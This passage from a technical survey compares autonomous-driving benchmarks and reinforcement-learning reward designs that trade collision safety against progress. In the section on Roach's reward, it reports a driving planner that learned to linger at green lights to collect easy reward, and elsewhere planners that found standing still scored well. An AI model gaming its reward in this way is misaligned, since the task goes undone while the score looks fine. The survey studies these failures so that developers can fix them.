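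The multiplication makes navhard much harsher. *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a planner that has a PDMS of 94.1, almost the human figure, but scores 47.0 on navhard.

The March 2026 leaderboard for navhard also bears on the cost of caution. These are the eight learned planners on it that use cameras:

| Planner | EP, first stage | EP, second stage | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
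| LTF | 84.1 | 85.1 | 25.1 |
| LTFv6 | 84.4 | 89.5 | 31.9 |
| NavFormer | 83.8 | 90.1 | 34.1 |
| RAP | 83.8 | 86.8 | 39.6 |
| ZTRS | 66.6 | 63.5 | 48.1 |
| GuideFlow | 79.6 | 77.5 | 51.5 |
| SimScale | 69.6 | 75.8 | 53.2 |
| DrivoR | 75.4 | 75.7 | 54.5 |

The four planners with the best overall scores collide less and leave the road less often than the other four, but they make less progress. DrivoR beats ZTRS on collisions, staying on the road and progress in both stages, so ZTRS drove more slowly than its level of safety required. The planners differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show whether training was responsible.

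A car that stood still in both stages and broke no other rule would score 0.69 × 0.69, or about 47 out of 100, which is higher than the first four planners in the table. In practice, many scenes begin with the car moving, so it would lose comfort points for braking hard to stop.

### Scores for longer drives

Four seconds is too short to show whether a car that stops will start again. The nuPlan benchmark, from which NAVSIM took most of its measures, runs a closed-loop simulation for 15 seconds. The planner receives the positions of other road users directly, rather than camera images, and chooses a new trajectory ten times a second.

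nuPlan's closed-loop score is also a product of penalties and a weighted average. The average gives a weight of 5 to progress, 5 to time-to-collision, 4 to keeping to the speed limit and 2 to comfort. Progress here means the distance relative to the human driver in the recording, so a planner that copies the human gets 100% and not 87.5%.

The important difference is an additional penalty, which reduces the whole score to zero if the car covers less than 20% of the human's distance. PDMS has no such minimum. The penalty prevents a stationary car from scoring well, but not a very slow one. A car that covers exactly 20% of the distance and does everything else perfectly scores (5 × 0.2 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 75%. Covering the full distance would add only another 25 percentage points.

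Tests in the CARLA simulator give the car a whole route to complete. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. In the widely used version, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as a car that drives to the halfway point without an infraction and then stops for good.

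That penalizes a collision much more heavily than PDMS does, since half a route can take minutes. But the basic driving score doesn't measure time, so a planner that takes twice as long over the route loses nothing, provided it stays within the time limit. Newer versions of CARLA's own leaderboard therefore add a penalty for driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, covers 44 types of traffic situation on 220 routes, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026). Its results include success rate, efficiency and comfort as well as the driving score. *DriveDPO* describes the success rate as the share of routes that the car finishes in time and without any violation. Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles, so it can exceed 100%. Comfort is the share of short stretches of driving in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within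 limits like nuPlan's.

Reporting efficiency separately from the driving score is useful because a developer can see that a car is driving more slowly even when the score is unchanged. The weakness of the efficiency measure is that it compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles. If the car is holding up a queue, the vehicles behind it are slow too, so the measure makes the car look more efficient than it is.

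The scores disagree most about a car that is stationary from the start:

| Measure | Result for a car that never moves |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 58, or 100 if the reference planner moves less than 5 metres |
| EPDMS, one stage | 69, or 100 if the reference planner hardly moves |
| nuPlan closed-loop score | 0, unless the human driver hardly moved either |
| CARLA driving score | 0 |
| Bench2Drive success rate | 0 |
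| Bench2Drive efficiency | Close to 0 while the traffic around it moves |
| Bench2Drive comfort | Close to perfect |

A developer who wants to measure the drawbacks of caution should therefore use at least one test that lasts long enough for the car to get stuck, and should look at distance or travel time separately from the total score. NAVSIM's short scenes are still useful for finding collisions with little computation. Comfort results mean little without the distance covered, because a car that stays still has the smoothest ride.

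### Comfort within a single plan

Passengers notice both acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Braking at 2 m/s² can feel smooth if the deceleration builds gradually, but it throws people forward if it reaches that level in a tenth of a second.

PDMS checks six quantities: acceleration along the road and sideways, total jerk, jerk along the road, the rate of turning and how quickly that rate changes. If any of them exceeds its limit at any moment in the four seconds, C is 0. The limits come from nuPlan, whose developers based them on human driving. They are generous enough that a car could brake firmly through an entire scene and still count as comfortable, since they allow braking at up to 4.05 m/s², about twice the 2 m/s² that Elayan and Kontar count as uncomfortable.

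In practice, almost every plan passes the comfort check. The baseline that never changes speed or direction scores 100, as do most learned planners. *NAVSIM* concludes from this that planners naturally learn to drive smoothly by imitating people. *FlowR2A* instead attributes the high scores to a known fault in the calculation, which labels nearly all trajectories as comfortable. If that is right, a C of 100 before and after safety training is no evidence that the ride stayed the same.

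History comfort, or HC, is meant to correct this. Cao and colleagues attach the last 1.5 seconds of the human's driving to the start of the plan and check the combined movement against the same kind of limits. If the car was cruising and the plan begins with sudden braking, the combined movement includes the jolt. HC can detect uncomfortable plans. *FlowR2A* lets a user request comfortable or uncomfortable trajectories, and HC fell to 18.0 when the researchers requested uncomfortable ones. For planners designed to drive well, it remains high, usually between 95 and 98.

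### Consistency between successive plans

A real car makes a new plan several times a second and drives only the first part of each, rather than following one plan for four seconds. The ride can therefore be unpleasant even when each plan is smooth, for example if one plan is to speed up past the van and the next is to stop behind it.

Extended comfort, or EC, compares the plans for two successive frames, which are half a second apart in NAVSIM. The two plans overlap for about 3.5 seconds. Over that period, the program calculates the root-mean-square difference between them, a kind of average that gives large differences extra weight. EC is 1 only if all four differences stay below their limits:

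| Quantity | Largest permitted difference |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.7 m/s² |
| Jerk | 0.5 m/s³ |
| Rate of turning | 0.1 rad/s |
| Change in the rate of turning | 0.1 rad/s² |

These limits are strict. Suppose both plans brake gently, building up to 2 m/s² over one second, but the newer plan begins half a second later. Their accelerations differ by 0.49 m/s² on this average, which is acceptable. Their jerks differ by 2 m/s³ for half a second at the beginning and again for half a second at the end. The average is √(4/3.5), or 1.07 m/s³, more than twice the limit. EC is 0, although a passenger would hardly notice which of the two plans the car followed. (The simulator's steering and speed controller would soften this somewhat.)

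A change of plan can also be correct, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. The human filter helps little here, because the human's two "plans" are overlapping pieces of one recorded drive and already contain the reaction to the pedestrian. The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, doesn't apply the filter to EC in its version of the score.

For the same reason, the human score of 90.1 is better read as roughly the highest achievable score than as a measure of how consistently people make decisions. Two pieces of one drive should agree almost perfectly, so the missing ten points presumably come from the way the simulator reproduces them.

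By that standard, *ReCogDrive* does very badly. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* gives these results on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes:

| Driver | Training | HC | EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 98.1 | 90.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | Imitation | 98.4 | 87.7 |
| TransFuser | Imitation | 98.3 | 87.2 |
| AutoDrive-P³ | Imitation, then RL | 98.3 | 80.6 |
| *ReCogDrive* | Imitation, then RL | 97.7 | 26.8 |

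*ReCogDrive*'s individual plans are nearly as smooth as a human's, but almost three quarters of them differ too much from the previous plan. Its EC is 26.8, compared with 90.1 for the human drivers. EC has a weight of 2 out of 16, so this difference lowers the planner's EPDMS by up to 7.9 points, about two thirds of its total gap to the human drivers. Cao and colleagues discourage using EPDMS on these scenes because the scenes lack the second stage, but the planner's EC is similarly poor on navhard, at 28.9 in the first stage and 34.7 in the second.

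RL may have made *ReCogDrive*'s plans less consistent, because the reward assessed each scene separately and didn't encourage the planner to stick to its previous plan. The planner could have learned to jump between two equally good trajectories without losing any reward. Testing this would require the planner's EC from before RL, but *ReCogDrive* uses the original measures for its before-and-after comparison. On those measures, C went from 100 to 99.8 and EP rose from 81.1 to 83.5. RL therefore didn't reduce progress in this case, but nearly every plan passes C, so we can't tell from it whether the plans became less consistent.

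Results from other planners suggest that a low EC neither requires RL nor always follows from it. AutoDrive-P³ was trained with RL and still has an EC of 80.6. PDM-Closed, the reference planner, uses written rules and no RL, yet it gets only 36.0 and 29.7 in the two stages of navhard. GoalFlow, which learned by imitating recorded trajectories, gets 40.4 in both.

PDM-Closed and GoalFlow both choose again among several options in every frame. PDM-Closed compares its combinations of speed and position, and GoalFlow selects an end point and then generates a path to it. A tiny change in the scene can change which option they choose. *FlowR2A* also selects each plan without regard to the one before, and attributes its lower EC to this.

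Random noise may also make *ReCogDrive*'s plans inconsistent. The planner generates each trajectory by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, and during RL it keeps a minimum amount of noise so that it tries varied plans. Doubling that minimum lowered C from 99.8 to 99.3, a noticeable drop for a measure that is so hard to fail. If some noise remains when the planner drives, two successive plans could differ even in an unchanged scene. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because DiffusionDrive generates its plans in a similar way and has an EC of 87.7.

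The low EC score is real, but this evidence is not enough to attribute it to safety training. A developer who still has the network from before RL could easily test this by running both versions on the same frames, with the same random noise, and comparing their EC. If the earlier version also scored about 27, the cause would be how the planner generates trajectories. If it scored 80, RL would be the cause, and adding a penalty for unnecessary changes of plan might fix the problem.

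It is also uncertain how much of this a passenger would feel. When Cao and colleagues compared their score with closed-loop results, they had to leave out EC because nuPlan doesn't support it. PDM-Closed has a poor EC, yet it is the best planner on nuPlan among those with exact knowledge of the scene. Much of the disagreement between two plans may be in their last seconds, which the car never drives because a newer plan replaces them first. A low EC is a good reason to run the planner in a closed-loop test and measure the car's actual acceleration and jerk to find out whether the ride is rough.

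## Setting the reward for safety and progress

Anyone who trains a planner by reinforcement learning has to decide how heavily to penalize a collision. PDMS penalizes one about as much as nine seconds of lost driving, which is far too little. A much larger penalty teaches a planner to avoid collisions, but it can also teach the planner to stay parked, since that is the surest way to avoid them.

### When standing still pays better than driving

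Suppose a completed drive earns a reward R, a crash costs a penalty C, and a parked car gets nothing. A planner that crashes in a share p of its drives then earns (1 − p)·R − p·C per drive on average. This is above zero only if

p < R / (R + C).

With C = 20R, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A planner that crashes in 5% of its drives gains 0.95R and loses 1.00R per drive on average, so it would earn more reward by standing still.

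| Penalty for a crash | Highest crash rate at which driving pays |
|---|---|
| R | 50% |
| 20R | 4.8% |
| 1,000R | 0.1% |
| 100,000R | 0.001% |

Developers can also use the table to choose a penalty based on the crash rate they would accept. A developer who would accept at most one crash in 100,000 drives should set the penalty at about 100,000 times the reward for a drive.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar calculation for nine published rewards, one of them for a racing game. Under seven of the nine, a car that crashes halfway to its destination gets a higher total reward than a car that stays parked, so driving scores higher than parking however often the planner crashes. The other two score parking above driving when a crash is certain. But even under the stricter of these, driving still scores higher than parking for a planner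 that crashes, by a rough estimate, 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

Such lenient rewards can be defended, because a penalty that suits a finished planner is far too heavy for a beginner, which crashes all the time. Even a planner that has learned from human driving may count as a beginner. In the Waymo study by Lu and colleagues, plain imitation failed in 4.4% of ten-second segments. If failures in successive segments were independent, that planner would complete a ten-minute drive without a failure only about 7% of the time. The expected reward for driving would then be positive only if the crash penalty were less than 7.5% of the reward for a completed drive.

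A huge penalty also makes learning slow. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) considered a reward that lies between −1 and 1 for every drive without an accident. If accidents have probability p, the penalty must be much larger than 1/p for accidents to have more than a small effect on the average reward. The variance of the reward is then roughly p times the square of the penalty. With one accident in 100,000 drives and a penalty of a million, the standard deviation is about 3,200, and measuring the average reward to within 0.1 would take around a billion drives. The researchers therefore left safety out of what the planner learns and used fixed rules to exclude dangerous trajectories.

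### Getting stuck on not driving

A large penalty can teach a car to stop even when driving would eventually earn more reward. With C = 20R, a skilled planner that crashes in 0.1% of its drives earns 0.98R, far more than a parked car. But training changes a planner in small steps and reinforces whatever raises the reward. The first steps away from standing still produce clumsy driving, which earns less than staying parked, so training returns the car to a standstill. Its skill then never improves, because it gathers no driving experience while parked.

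Researchers call this a local optimum (or a local minimum, if they count penalties instead of rewards). Every small change makes the result worse, but a large change would improve it.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes cars that froze in this way. They trained in a simulator that could let a run continue after a collision, so a car that drove badly could collect one penalty after another. Some cars learned to stay safely on the road without heading for their destination. The recommended remedy is to make sure the cars also receive enough positive reward early in training, for instance by making them try more varied actions.

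A small reward for moving may also help. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) gives a car 0.00025 points for each time step in which it drives along the road at 2.5 metres per second or more. A thousand such steps earn as much as reaching one waypoint, so this term can hardly distort the rest of the reward, but it makes moving slightly better than standing still.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the planner improves. This lets the planner practise while it is still unskilled, and the full penalty applies by the end of training.

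Another remedy is to start with a planner that can already drive. *MindDrive* (2025) took an imitation-trained planner and added penalties for collisions, running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs. Reinforcement learning raised its driving score by 2.19 points and its success rate by 5.79 points, so the penalties evidently did not teach it to stay still. Neither measure depends on travel time as long as the car finishes within the time limit, so the penalties could still have made the planner slower.

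The training program can also score good plans that the planner would never have tried. ZTRS, the planner presented in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), learned without copying human drivers. It chooses among 16,384 fixed trajectories, and the program scores all of them in every training scene. If one passes the van safely, the planner learns from it even if it would otherwise have chosen to stop.

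ZTRS did learn to drive, but it has the lowest progress of the eight camera-based planners on the navhard leaderboard, so a planner can avoid the standstill and still drive slowly. The reward may be part of the cause, since ZTRS was trained on EPDMS, in which progress makes up only 5/16 of the weighted average.

### Waymo's reward for keeping a distance

The reward that Lu and colleagues used in 2022 has no term for progress. It has two parts, which the training program adds together at every time step:

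- for collisions, min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle;
- for leaving the road, min(e − 1, 0), where e is how far inside the road edge the car is. This part can't fall below −2.

A car with at least a metre of room on every side gets zero, the highest possible reward. At 60 centimetres from the double-parked van it gets −0.4 per step, and at 20 centimetres −0.8. This penalises the planner for getting too close, before any failure occurs. The planner failed more often with a simpler reward of −1 for a collision or road departure and 0 otherwise.

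This reward alone would teach a planner to wait behind the van whenever passing left less than a metre of room. Imitating human drivers gave the planner a reason to move. The full objective was the expected reward plus a weight λ times a measure of how likely the planner was to choose the human driver's actions, and training used one imitation update for every eight RL updates. Lu and colleagues called the combined method BC-SAC and expected the planner to rely on imitation in familiar situations and on the reward in unfamiliar ones.

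To find difficult scenes, they trained a separate network on about 86,000 labelled examples. It predicted whether Waymo's own planner would collide or nearly collide if it drove the scene again in simulation. They then trained each method on all scenes, on the hardest 10% and on the hardest 1%, three times each. Most methods did best with the hardest 10%, which gave these results:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
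|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Stronger imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

BC-SAC's gain on the hardest scenes is large, but across all scenes the failure rate fell only from 3.64% to 2.81%, while route progress fell from 98% to 88%. Over a hundred ten-second segments, or 1,000 seconds of driving, BC-SAC prevented 0.83 failures and lost the distance that the human driver covers in about 104 seconds. It therefore lost roughly two minutes of progress for each failure it prevented.

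That would be worthwhile to prevent a real collision, but only if no other method could provide the same safety with less loss of progress, and MGAIL appears to do so. MGAIL trains in simulation, learning to drive so that a second network can't distinguish its driving from a human's. On all scenes it failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and covered nine percentage points more of the route. The difference in failures, 0.36 points, is about as large as the variation between training runs, so MGAIL may not really be safer. But it was clearly faster and apparently no less safe, so BC-SAC was probably below the safety-progress frontier in ordinary driving. On the hardest 1% of scenes, BC-SAC failed less often than MGAIL, and by a wider margin, 2.59% against 4.21%.

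The planner trained with RL alone covered only 71% of the human driver's distance and failed twice as often as BC-SAC. It also swerved and accelerated abruptly. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) points out that if other traffic reacts to the car, the best policy under this reward would be never to move. In Waymo's simulation, though, a stationary car wasn't safe, because the other cars followed their recorded paths and drove into it.

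The choice of training scenes also affected progress. BC-SAC covered 95% of the human distance when trained on all scenes, 88% when trained on the hardest tenth and 75% when trained on the hardest hundredth. The trend is only rough, because progress varied between runs by 9 points with all scenes and 17 with the hardest hundredth. But plain imitation, which has no safety reward, also fell, from 99% to 98% and then 94%. Perhaps a planner that sees mostly dangerous scenes learns to treat ordinary ones as dangerous. If safety training slows the car, developers should therefore check the choice of scenes as well as the reward.

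Lu and colleagues then tried adding a reward for progress. A small one recovered a significant amount of progress without a major loss of safety, while a large one made the planner worse. This is good evidence that part of the original ten-point loss was avoidable, though not that all of it was. They tested the progress reward in a series of smaller experiments, and the main results, including the 88%, come from a planner without it.

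### Multiplying progress by penalties

CaRL begins with progress and makes violations reduce it. Its reward for each time step is

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalty factors) − T.

Each factor is 1 if the car obeys the corresponding rule and smaller if it doesn't. The relevant factor drops to 0 if the car is on a pavement or in an oncoming lane. It falls gradually to 0 as the car drifts from the middle of its lane to the lane marking, or as its speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. A dangerously short time-to-collision halves the reward for progress, and in CARLA the reduction lasts for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Uncomfortable driving reduces the reward by up to half over the same period.

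Serious violations end the drive. These include any collision, leaving the road, running a red light and standing almost still for more than 90 seconds. T is an extra deduction of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

The stop-or-drive calculation now favors driving, even for a planner that drives very badly early in training. A whole route is worth 100 points, and a car that crashes keeps what it has earned, so driving the first 1% of the route correctly makes up for the 1-point deduction. The main deterrent is losing the points for the rest of the route, and this loss grows as the planner improves. A planner that rarely gets past 5% of the route loses little by crashing, while a skilled planner that crashes halfway loses 50 points. The effect is similar to raising the penalty gradually, but nobody has to choose a schedule.

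Ending the reward at a collision may be enough, even without a penalty. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), whose reward differs in other ways, reports that its planner learned to drive safely with a collision penalty of zero, as long as it received no reward after a collision.

Penalties for faults a planner can't avoid early in training, such as jerky driving, should never reduce the reward to zero, because the planner would then get no reward whatever it did. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses the same idea in a newer reward, where most factors can't fall below 0.1 and the comfort factor can't fall below 0.5. A collision or a clear departure from the road gives a fixed reward of −5 instead.

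CaRL's weakness is that it deters crashes less towards the end of the route. A car with 5% of its route left loses only 6 points by crashing. On nuPlan, where a simulation always lasts 15 seconds, a car could finish its route early, after which a crash no longer reduced its reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that planners drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. They therefore awarded 60 of the 100 points for getting through the 15 seconds. But a car that stops at once and stays there also gets those 60 points, so the bonus brings back some of the incentive to stand still.

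Training favors finishing the route sooner only because it discounts later rewards, by 1% per step. The reward itself is no larger for an earlier finish. At ten steps a second, progress made ten seconds from now counts for 37% as much as the same progress now. If the road is clear, passing the van now is therefore much better than passing it later.

### The planner that waited at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with that of Roach, a 2021 planner whose design had become standard for RL in CARLA. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction, each of which measures how close the car is to a target calculated by hand-written rules.

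The target speed at a red light is zero, so a car that waits there gets the full speed reward at every step. Traffic lights in CARLA have long reds and short greens. The planner sometimes learned to keep waiting when the light turned green, because the light would soon turn red and bring more easy reward, and waiting carried no risk of a crash. In many training runs it eventually stopped doing this. But one fully trained planner still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, which a passenger would take for caution, and sped up to 5 once it was past. It presumably slowed down to give the light more time to turn red before it arrived.

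CaRL's reward removes that incentive, since a route contains only 100 points and a waiting car collects none of them.

The two rewards also responded differently to a technical change. For each update, the training program averages over a batch of simulated moments, and a larger batch gives a less noisy average. Jaeger and colleagues trained planners with both rewards and two batch sizes, and measured their driving scores:

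| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach: sum of separate terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL: progress times penalties | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, Roach's reward produced a planner that didn't drive at all on many routes. It collected the rewards for position and direction, which a stationary car can get, and gave up part of the speed reward. By the end of training it had started to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches had been pushing the planner out of this local optimum, and that larger batches averaged the noise out.

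Each figure is the mean of five training runs, and the fall from 34 to 2 is far too large to be chance. The difference between 38 and 34 could be chance, because the runs with Roach's reward and the small batch typically varied by 7 points. CaRL's reward also did worse than Roach's with the small batch. Its main advantage is that it allows larger batches, which make much more training possible. With 300 million samples, the driving score rose to 64.

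PDM-Lite, the best planner in that comparison, scored 73. It follows written rules and has information about the test scenarios that no real car would have. It completed every route and hit other vehicles half as often as CaRL did, but it averaged 12.5 km/h, compared with CaRL's 16.4.

On nuPlan, however, CaRL improved safety without losing progress compared with the best planner trained purely by imitation. In non-reactive traffic, both covered about 94% of the route, and CaRL's collision score was 97.4 against 95.9. In traffic that reacted to the car, CaRL scored higher on both measures. Its comfort score was lower, at 89.1 against 94.6 in non-reactive traffic. CaRL has driven only in simulation. It also received exact positions rather than camera images, so these results don't show what the same reward would do for a planner that has to interpret images.

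### Paying for progress only when the plan is safe

Adding a progress reward to the other reward terms also rewards dangerous plans for getting farther. The alternative is to give the progress reward only to plans that pass every safety check. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a bonus in *CARE-Drive* at the research institute of the Chinese car maker Chery. Their planner produces a trajectory by imitation, and further networks then correct its positions and headings. They trained these networks with RL on groups of eight sampled plans per scene.

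The reward for the position network is

PDMS + λ · EP · (2 − EP)

if the plan has full marks for collisions, staying on the road, time-to-collision and comfort. Otherwise it is just PDMS. The bonus grows quickly at low progress and levels off near full progress, so a slow plan gains most from speeding up. Raising EP from 0 to 0.5 brings three quarters of the whole bonus.

All versions started from the same partly trained planner and received the same amount of further training. Only the weight λ differed. The last column of this table applies the stop-or-drive calculation to a four-second scene in which a stationary car gets 7/12, a crash gets 0 and a safe plan with full progress gets 1 + λ. The values in that column don't come from *CARE-Drive*.

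| Weight λ | PDMS | Crash risk at which driving still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.738 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 88.749 | 61% |
| 1 | 88.840 | 71% |
| 2 | 88.720 | 81% |

The bonus raised the total score by 0.1 points at a weight of 1, but the gain disappeared at a weight of 2. The 0.1 points may be chance, because Ma and colleagues' 95% intervals were 0.3 to 0.4 points wide when they compared similarly small changes to the reward. The test reports only the total score for each weight, so we can't tell whether the car got any farther.

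The last column shows a limit of the safety condition. The planner receives the bonus only if its plan turns out to be safe, but it can't be sure of that when it chooses. A larger bonus therefore still makes a risky plan more attractive. The bonus also doesn't discourage plans that only just pass the checks, and a small error in a new scene can turn such a plan into a violation. Either effect could explain why the highest weight did not help.

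Ma and colleagues also tried the opposite change, an additional penalty for collisions and leaving the road. They applied it to the position network in one version and to the heading network in another, and counted the scenes with less than full marks among 12,146:

| Reward | Collision check | Road check | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 204 | 497 | 88.837 |
| Penalty on positions | 208 | 502 | 88.682 |
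| Penalty on headings | 201 | 522 | 88.655 |

The penalty didn't make the planner safer. One likely reason is that PDMS already gives zero to a plan that leaves the road or hits another vehicle, so such plans were usually below their group's average before the change. The penalty put them further below it, but the training program then rescaled the differences to their usual size. If all eight plans in a scene leave the road, the penalty still gives the planner no example of staying on it.

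### Tuning the weights

Knox and colleagues learned from eight research groups how they had designed the rewards in their papers on RL driving. All eight had chosen terms and weights, trained a planner, watched how it drove and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This can work for one planner, but the weights are then tuned to the training method, simulator and length of training that the researchers happened to use.

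The experiments with CaRL show that reward weights can transfer badly. Roach's driving score fell from 34 to 2 with its weights unchanged. Jaeger and colleagues also replaced their multiplied reward with a sum that used the weights of the nuPlan score. On nuPlan, with twice as much training, this raised progress from 94.4% to 96.1% and comfort from 89.1 to 97.1 in non-reactive traffic, while the collision score hardly changed. In CARLA, the same kind of reward made the planner worse because training got stuck in a policy of not driving. A stationary car satisfies the terms for time-to-collision, speed limit and comfort, which together have 11/16 of the weight. On nuPlan, the car can't avoid driving because it starts each scene at the human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops.

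Away from such extremes, the exact weights may matter little. *Driving is a Game* (2025), whose planner predicts how other drivers will respond, found that changing the combination of weights had only a minor effect on performance in a set of hard nuPlan scenes. Removing a term altogether noticeably hurt performance, and removing the progress term hurt it most. Removing the collision terms did more harm in scenes with more interaction between vehicles.

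This fits the results of the two progress bonuses. Waymo's reward had no progress term, and adding a small one helped a lot. PDMS already gives progress 5/12 of its weighted average, and a further bonus gained almost nothing. So a developer whose planner has become too slow should first check whether the reward includes a progress term, and whether a stationary car can still earn most of the reward. Correcting either fault can make the car faster without making it less safe. Once both are corrected, giving progress more weight mainly trades safety for speed, and any remaining avoidable loss probably has another cause, such as the choice of training scenes or the order in which the planner learns its objectives.

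Searching for the best weights also takes a lot of computing time, because each combination needs its own training run. CaRL's longest run in CARLA took a week on eight GPUs, so trying ten values of a single weight would take ten weeks on the same machine. A penalty controls the violation rate only indirectly, so a developer who can accept one violation in 1,000 drives has to keep retraining with different penalties until the planner reaches that rate. With a limit on violations, the developer can specify that rate directly in the training problem.

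## Deciding whether to train for progress or safety first

A developer can change the reward during training. Knox and colleagues suggested raising the collision penalty gradually, so that an untrained planner has time to practise. A similar idea may help a planner that can already drive but has learned to drive timidly. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* presents such a method, Run-then-Walk, which trains a planner first for progress and then for safety. In the main experiment, this order gave the most progress of the five training recipes, but more collisions than training for safety alone.

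### How GRPO learns from a group of plans

Both stages use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for language models. For each scene, the training program does the following:

1. It samples a group of plans from the planner, often eight.
2. It scores every plan with the reward.
3. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the scores are. This gives the plan's advantage.
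5. It adjusts the network so that plans with a positive advantage become more likely and plans with a negative one less likely. Once a plan's probability has changed by a set amount, typically 20%, there is no further incentive to change it in that update.
6. In the same update, it penalises the planner for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of an earlier version.

Suppose a parked car narrows the lane but leaves enough room to pass, and the program samples four plans. The reward is PDMS, NAVSIM's overall score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

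| Plan | EP | Reward | Reward minus the mean (0.67) | Advantage (divided by 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at normal speed | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.84 |
| Passes slowly | 0.8 | 0.92 | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| Brakes and waits | 0.4 | 0.75 | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| Hits the parked car | – | 0 | −0.67 | −1.69 |

Waiting is the worst of the three safe plans, but training makes it more likely because the crash lowered the mean. If the fourth plan had also passed slowly instead of crashing, the mean would be 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.09. Waiting would then have an advantage of −1.61, and training would make it much less likely.

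Because step 4 divides by the standard deviation, training discourages the crash in the first group (−1.69) about as strongly as the waiting in the second (−1.61), although the crash loses four times as much reward compared with the best plan. *Plan-R1* (2025) criticises GRPO for this. Groups that contain unsafe plans have more widely spread rewards, so the division weakens the training signal in the scenes where safety matters most.

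*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) reports that the division helps in driving. Without it, small improvements would hardly count, because a plan that came 10 centimetres closer to the recorded path would gain only about 0.02 in reward, while differences of more than five metres would be worth up to 1. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns distance from the recorded path and the criticism in *Plan-R1* concerns collisions.

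Group size also matters. *AutoDrive-P³* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of four and eight plans on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The larger groups lowered the average collision rate from 0.13% to 0.06%. Training eventually collapsed without the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

*ReCogDrive* has a different way of keeping the planner close to its earlier version. During RL, the planner also imitates plans sampled from the version before RL. The weight of this imitation affects progress as well as safety:

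| Weight of imitation during RL | NC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 98.3 | 81.1 | 86.8 |
| 0.001 | 97.0 | 78.9 | 85.9 |
| 0.01 | 98.2 | 83.5 | 89.6 |
| 0.1 | 98.1 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

The lowest weight let the planner change the most from its earlier version, but the planner ended up both slower and less safe than before RL. Lowering the weight is therefore not a reliable way to gain progress.

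### Five ways to train the same planner

The main Run-then-Walk experiment uses AutoDrive-P³, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model names the important objects in the scene, predicts what they will do and then writes the car's trajectory as text. The experiment uses its fast mode, which skips the written reasoning. After imitation learning, this planner had an EP of 81.7 and a PDMS of 87.8. Human drivers have an EP of 87.5, so the planner was already driving more slowly than people before any safety training.

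The reward for the progress stage is PDMS itself. The researchers call it a progress reward because EP has 5/12 of the weight and is the easiest part to improve. The reward for the safety stage is

G × (NC + DAC + E).

G is a safety gate. It is 0 if the plan hits a vehicle or a person or leaves the road, and 1 otherwise. NC and DAC are NAVSIM's collision and road scores, and E is an endpoint reward for finishing near the place where the human driver was after four seconds. A plan that passes the gate gets between 1.5 and 3 points, and a plan that fails gets nothing. (Hitting a traffic cone only halves NC, so such a plan still passes.)

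The researchers compared five recipes:

| Training after imitation | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both together | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Safety, then progress | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Progress, then safety | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

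Safety-only training lowered EP only slightly, from 81.7 to 81.5. The planner had already learned to drive slowly from imitation, and the safety training didn't correct this, so it mostly missed a gain in progress rather than losing progress it already had.

Training on PDMS alone lowered PDMS from 87.8 to 85.7. According to the researchers, the planner first learned to drive farther, because that raised its reward fastest, but it also collided and left the road more often. It began to correct these errors only after EP levelled off. By then it was searching for the safest way to drive aggressively, which limited how good it could become.

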